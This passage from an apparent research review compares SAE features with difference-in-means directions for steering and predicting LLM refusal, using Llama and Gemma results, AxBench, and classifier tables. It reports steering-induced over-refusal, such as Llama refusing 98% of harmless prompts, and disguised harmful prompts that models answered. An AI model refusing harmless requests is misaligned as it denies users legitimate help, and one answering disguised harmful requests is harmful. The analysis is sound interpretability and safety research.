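In Llama, the features did worse than the directions. At the strongest setting, they made the model refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones for ten of the eleven kinds of refusal. The refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones averaged −11 points, compared with about 0.5 for the directions. With features for help with crimes, Llama refused 98% of harmless prompts but 59% of harmful ones.

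A model that refused everything would have a gap of zero, so saturation can't explain a negative gap. Broken or irrelevant replies might explain it if they were more common on harmful prompts and the judge did not count them as refusals. The results at weaker settings fit this explanation. When the team increased the steering strength of the incomplete-request features by a fifth, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 77%, while refusal of harmless prompts stayed at 95% or more. The metrics cover only refusals, so they don't measure how much the edits damaged Llama's other abilities.

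The Llama dictionary may also not match the steered model. The paper names that model as Llama-3-8B and states in a footnote that the SAEs match the steered models, but the Llama SAEs come from a release for Llama-3.1-8B, a later version. If the feature experiments used Llama 3, the features came from a different model's activations. If they used Llama 3.1 and the direction experiments used Llama 3, the two methods were tested on different models. Both methods ran on the model that the SAEs fit only if the paper misnames the model throughout.

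Even then, the direction was added at layer 16, in the middle of the network, while the features came from a late layer. The Llama results are thus poor evidence that features steer refusal worse than a direction does, but they do show that features selected by a reasonable score can steer badly.

### Comparisons on other concepts

Studies of refusal leave open which method steers better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods more broadly, testing them on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with hundreds of concepts, such as a topic or a style of text. A judge rated whether each reply expressed the concept, stayed relevant to the instruction and was fluent. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive and did worse than the difference-in-means direction.

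The benchmark put SAEs at a disadvantage that matters less for refusal. It took concepts from the automatic labels of SAE features and steered with the feature whose label matched. Such a label can be accurate even if the feature has little effect on the output. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and report that steering improved two- to threefold, which brought SAEs close to methods trained on labelled examples. The later improvement in *Steering LLMs?* also came from a new way of labelling features. These results suggest that much of the original gap came from choosing the wrong features.

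Researchers who study refusal usually choose features by their effect or their closeness to the refusal direction, so they already avoid the worst of the labelling problem. Filtering by output score may even be harmful for refusal, since it could discard middle-layer features that cause refusal through later layers.

*AxBench* also tests a different task. A concept edit succeeds if the concept appears in every reply, whereas a useful refusal edit has to change replies to harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones. An edit that made the model fluently refuse every request would be a perfect concept edit but useless for controlling refusal. *AxBench* is therefore reasonable evidence that SAE features aren't better steering vectors by default, but weak evidence about which method gives fewer over-refusals.

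### Detecting harm or predicting refusal

Features could still help recognise harmful requests even if they offer no advantage in steering, but the published results appear to conflict. Yeo and colleagues found that a classifier using only refusal features generalised better than one using the full activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the opposite in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025).

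The two teams used their classifiers to predict different things. Yeo and colleagues trained theirs to separate plainly worded harmful prompts from harmless ones, then tested the classifiers on new plain harmful prompts and on disguised harmful prompts that the model had answered. They counted "harmful" as the correct label for the plain prompts and "harmless" for the disguised ones, because the model had treated the disguised prompts as harmless. The test therefore measures how well the classifiers predict whether the model will refuse.

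The last column of the table rescores the disguised prompts by their actual content, which is possible because every prompt not labelled "harmless" must have been labelled "harmful".

| Model | Classifier input | Plain prompts labelled harmful | Disguised prompts labelled harmless | Published average | Disguised prompts labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Full activation | 85% | 52% | 68% | 48% |
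| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 88% | 85% | 86% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full activation | 97% | 3% | 51% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal features | 83% | 66% | 75% | 34% |

The refusal features have the higher published scores because they missed most of the disguised harmful prompts. Those are the prompts on which steering towards refusal is needed, so a gate that triggers the steering should catch them. A gate built on the refusal features would flag only 15% of them in Gemma and 34% in Llama, while one built on the full activation would flag 48% and 97%.

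The rescored figures don't prove that the full activation is good at detecting harm, because the test contains no harmless prompts. A classifier that labelled every prompt harmful would get a perfect score. In Llama, the control classifier nearly did that, labelling about 99% of both groups harmful. Its published average was 51%, the same as the full activation's. The full-activation classifier might have recognised the harm in the disguised prompts, or it might have treated any unusual prompt as harmful. Testing it on equally elaborate harmless prompts would distinguish these explanations.

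Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent, so they counted a disguised harmful prompt as harmful whether or not the model answered it. A classifier trained on the full activation was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. A single SAE feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features did well on prompts similar to the training data but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

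They also trained a classifier on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. It too did worse on unfamiliar prompts, even though it could use all of the reconstructed information. This suggests that the SAE itself discards information about harmful intent, so a better choice of features wouldn't fully solve the problem. *AxBench* found similar results for other concepts, with difference-in-means among the best methods for detecting them and SAE features much worse.

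The results are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are treated as separate targets. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so a classifier can correctly detect harm but wrongly predict a refusal. The full activation contains information about both. Among plain prompts, the harmful ones are usually also the ones the model refuses, so training on them doesn't favor either signal. Restricting the classifier's input to refusal features selects the refusal signal before training.

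Yeo and colleagues do not show that an SAE is necessary even for predicting refusal. They could have given a classifier only the activation's component along the refusal direction, a single number that should also be low when a disguise prevents refusal. They could also have trained the full-activation classifier to predict whether the model refused, with disguised prompts among the examples. Without those baselines, they cannot rule out that the higher score comes from selecting the relevant signal for the classifier, which the difference-in-means direction could also do.
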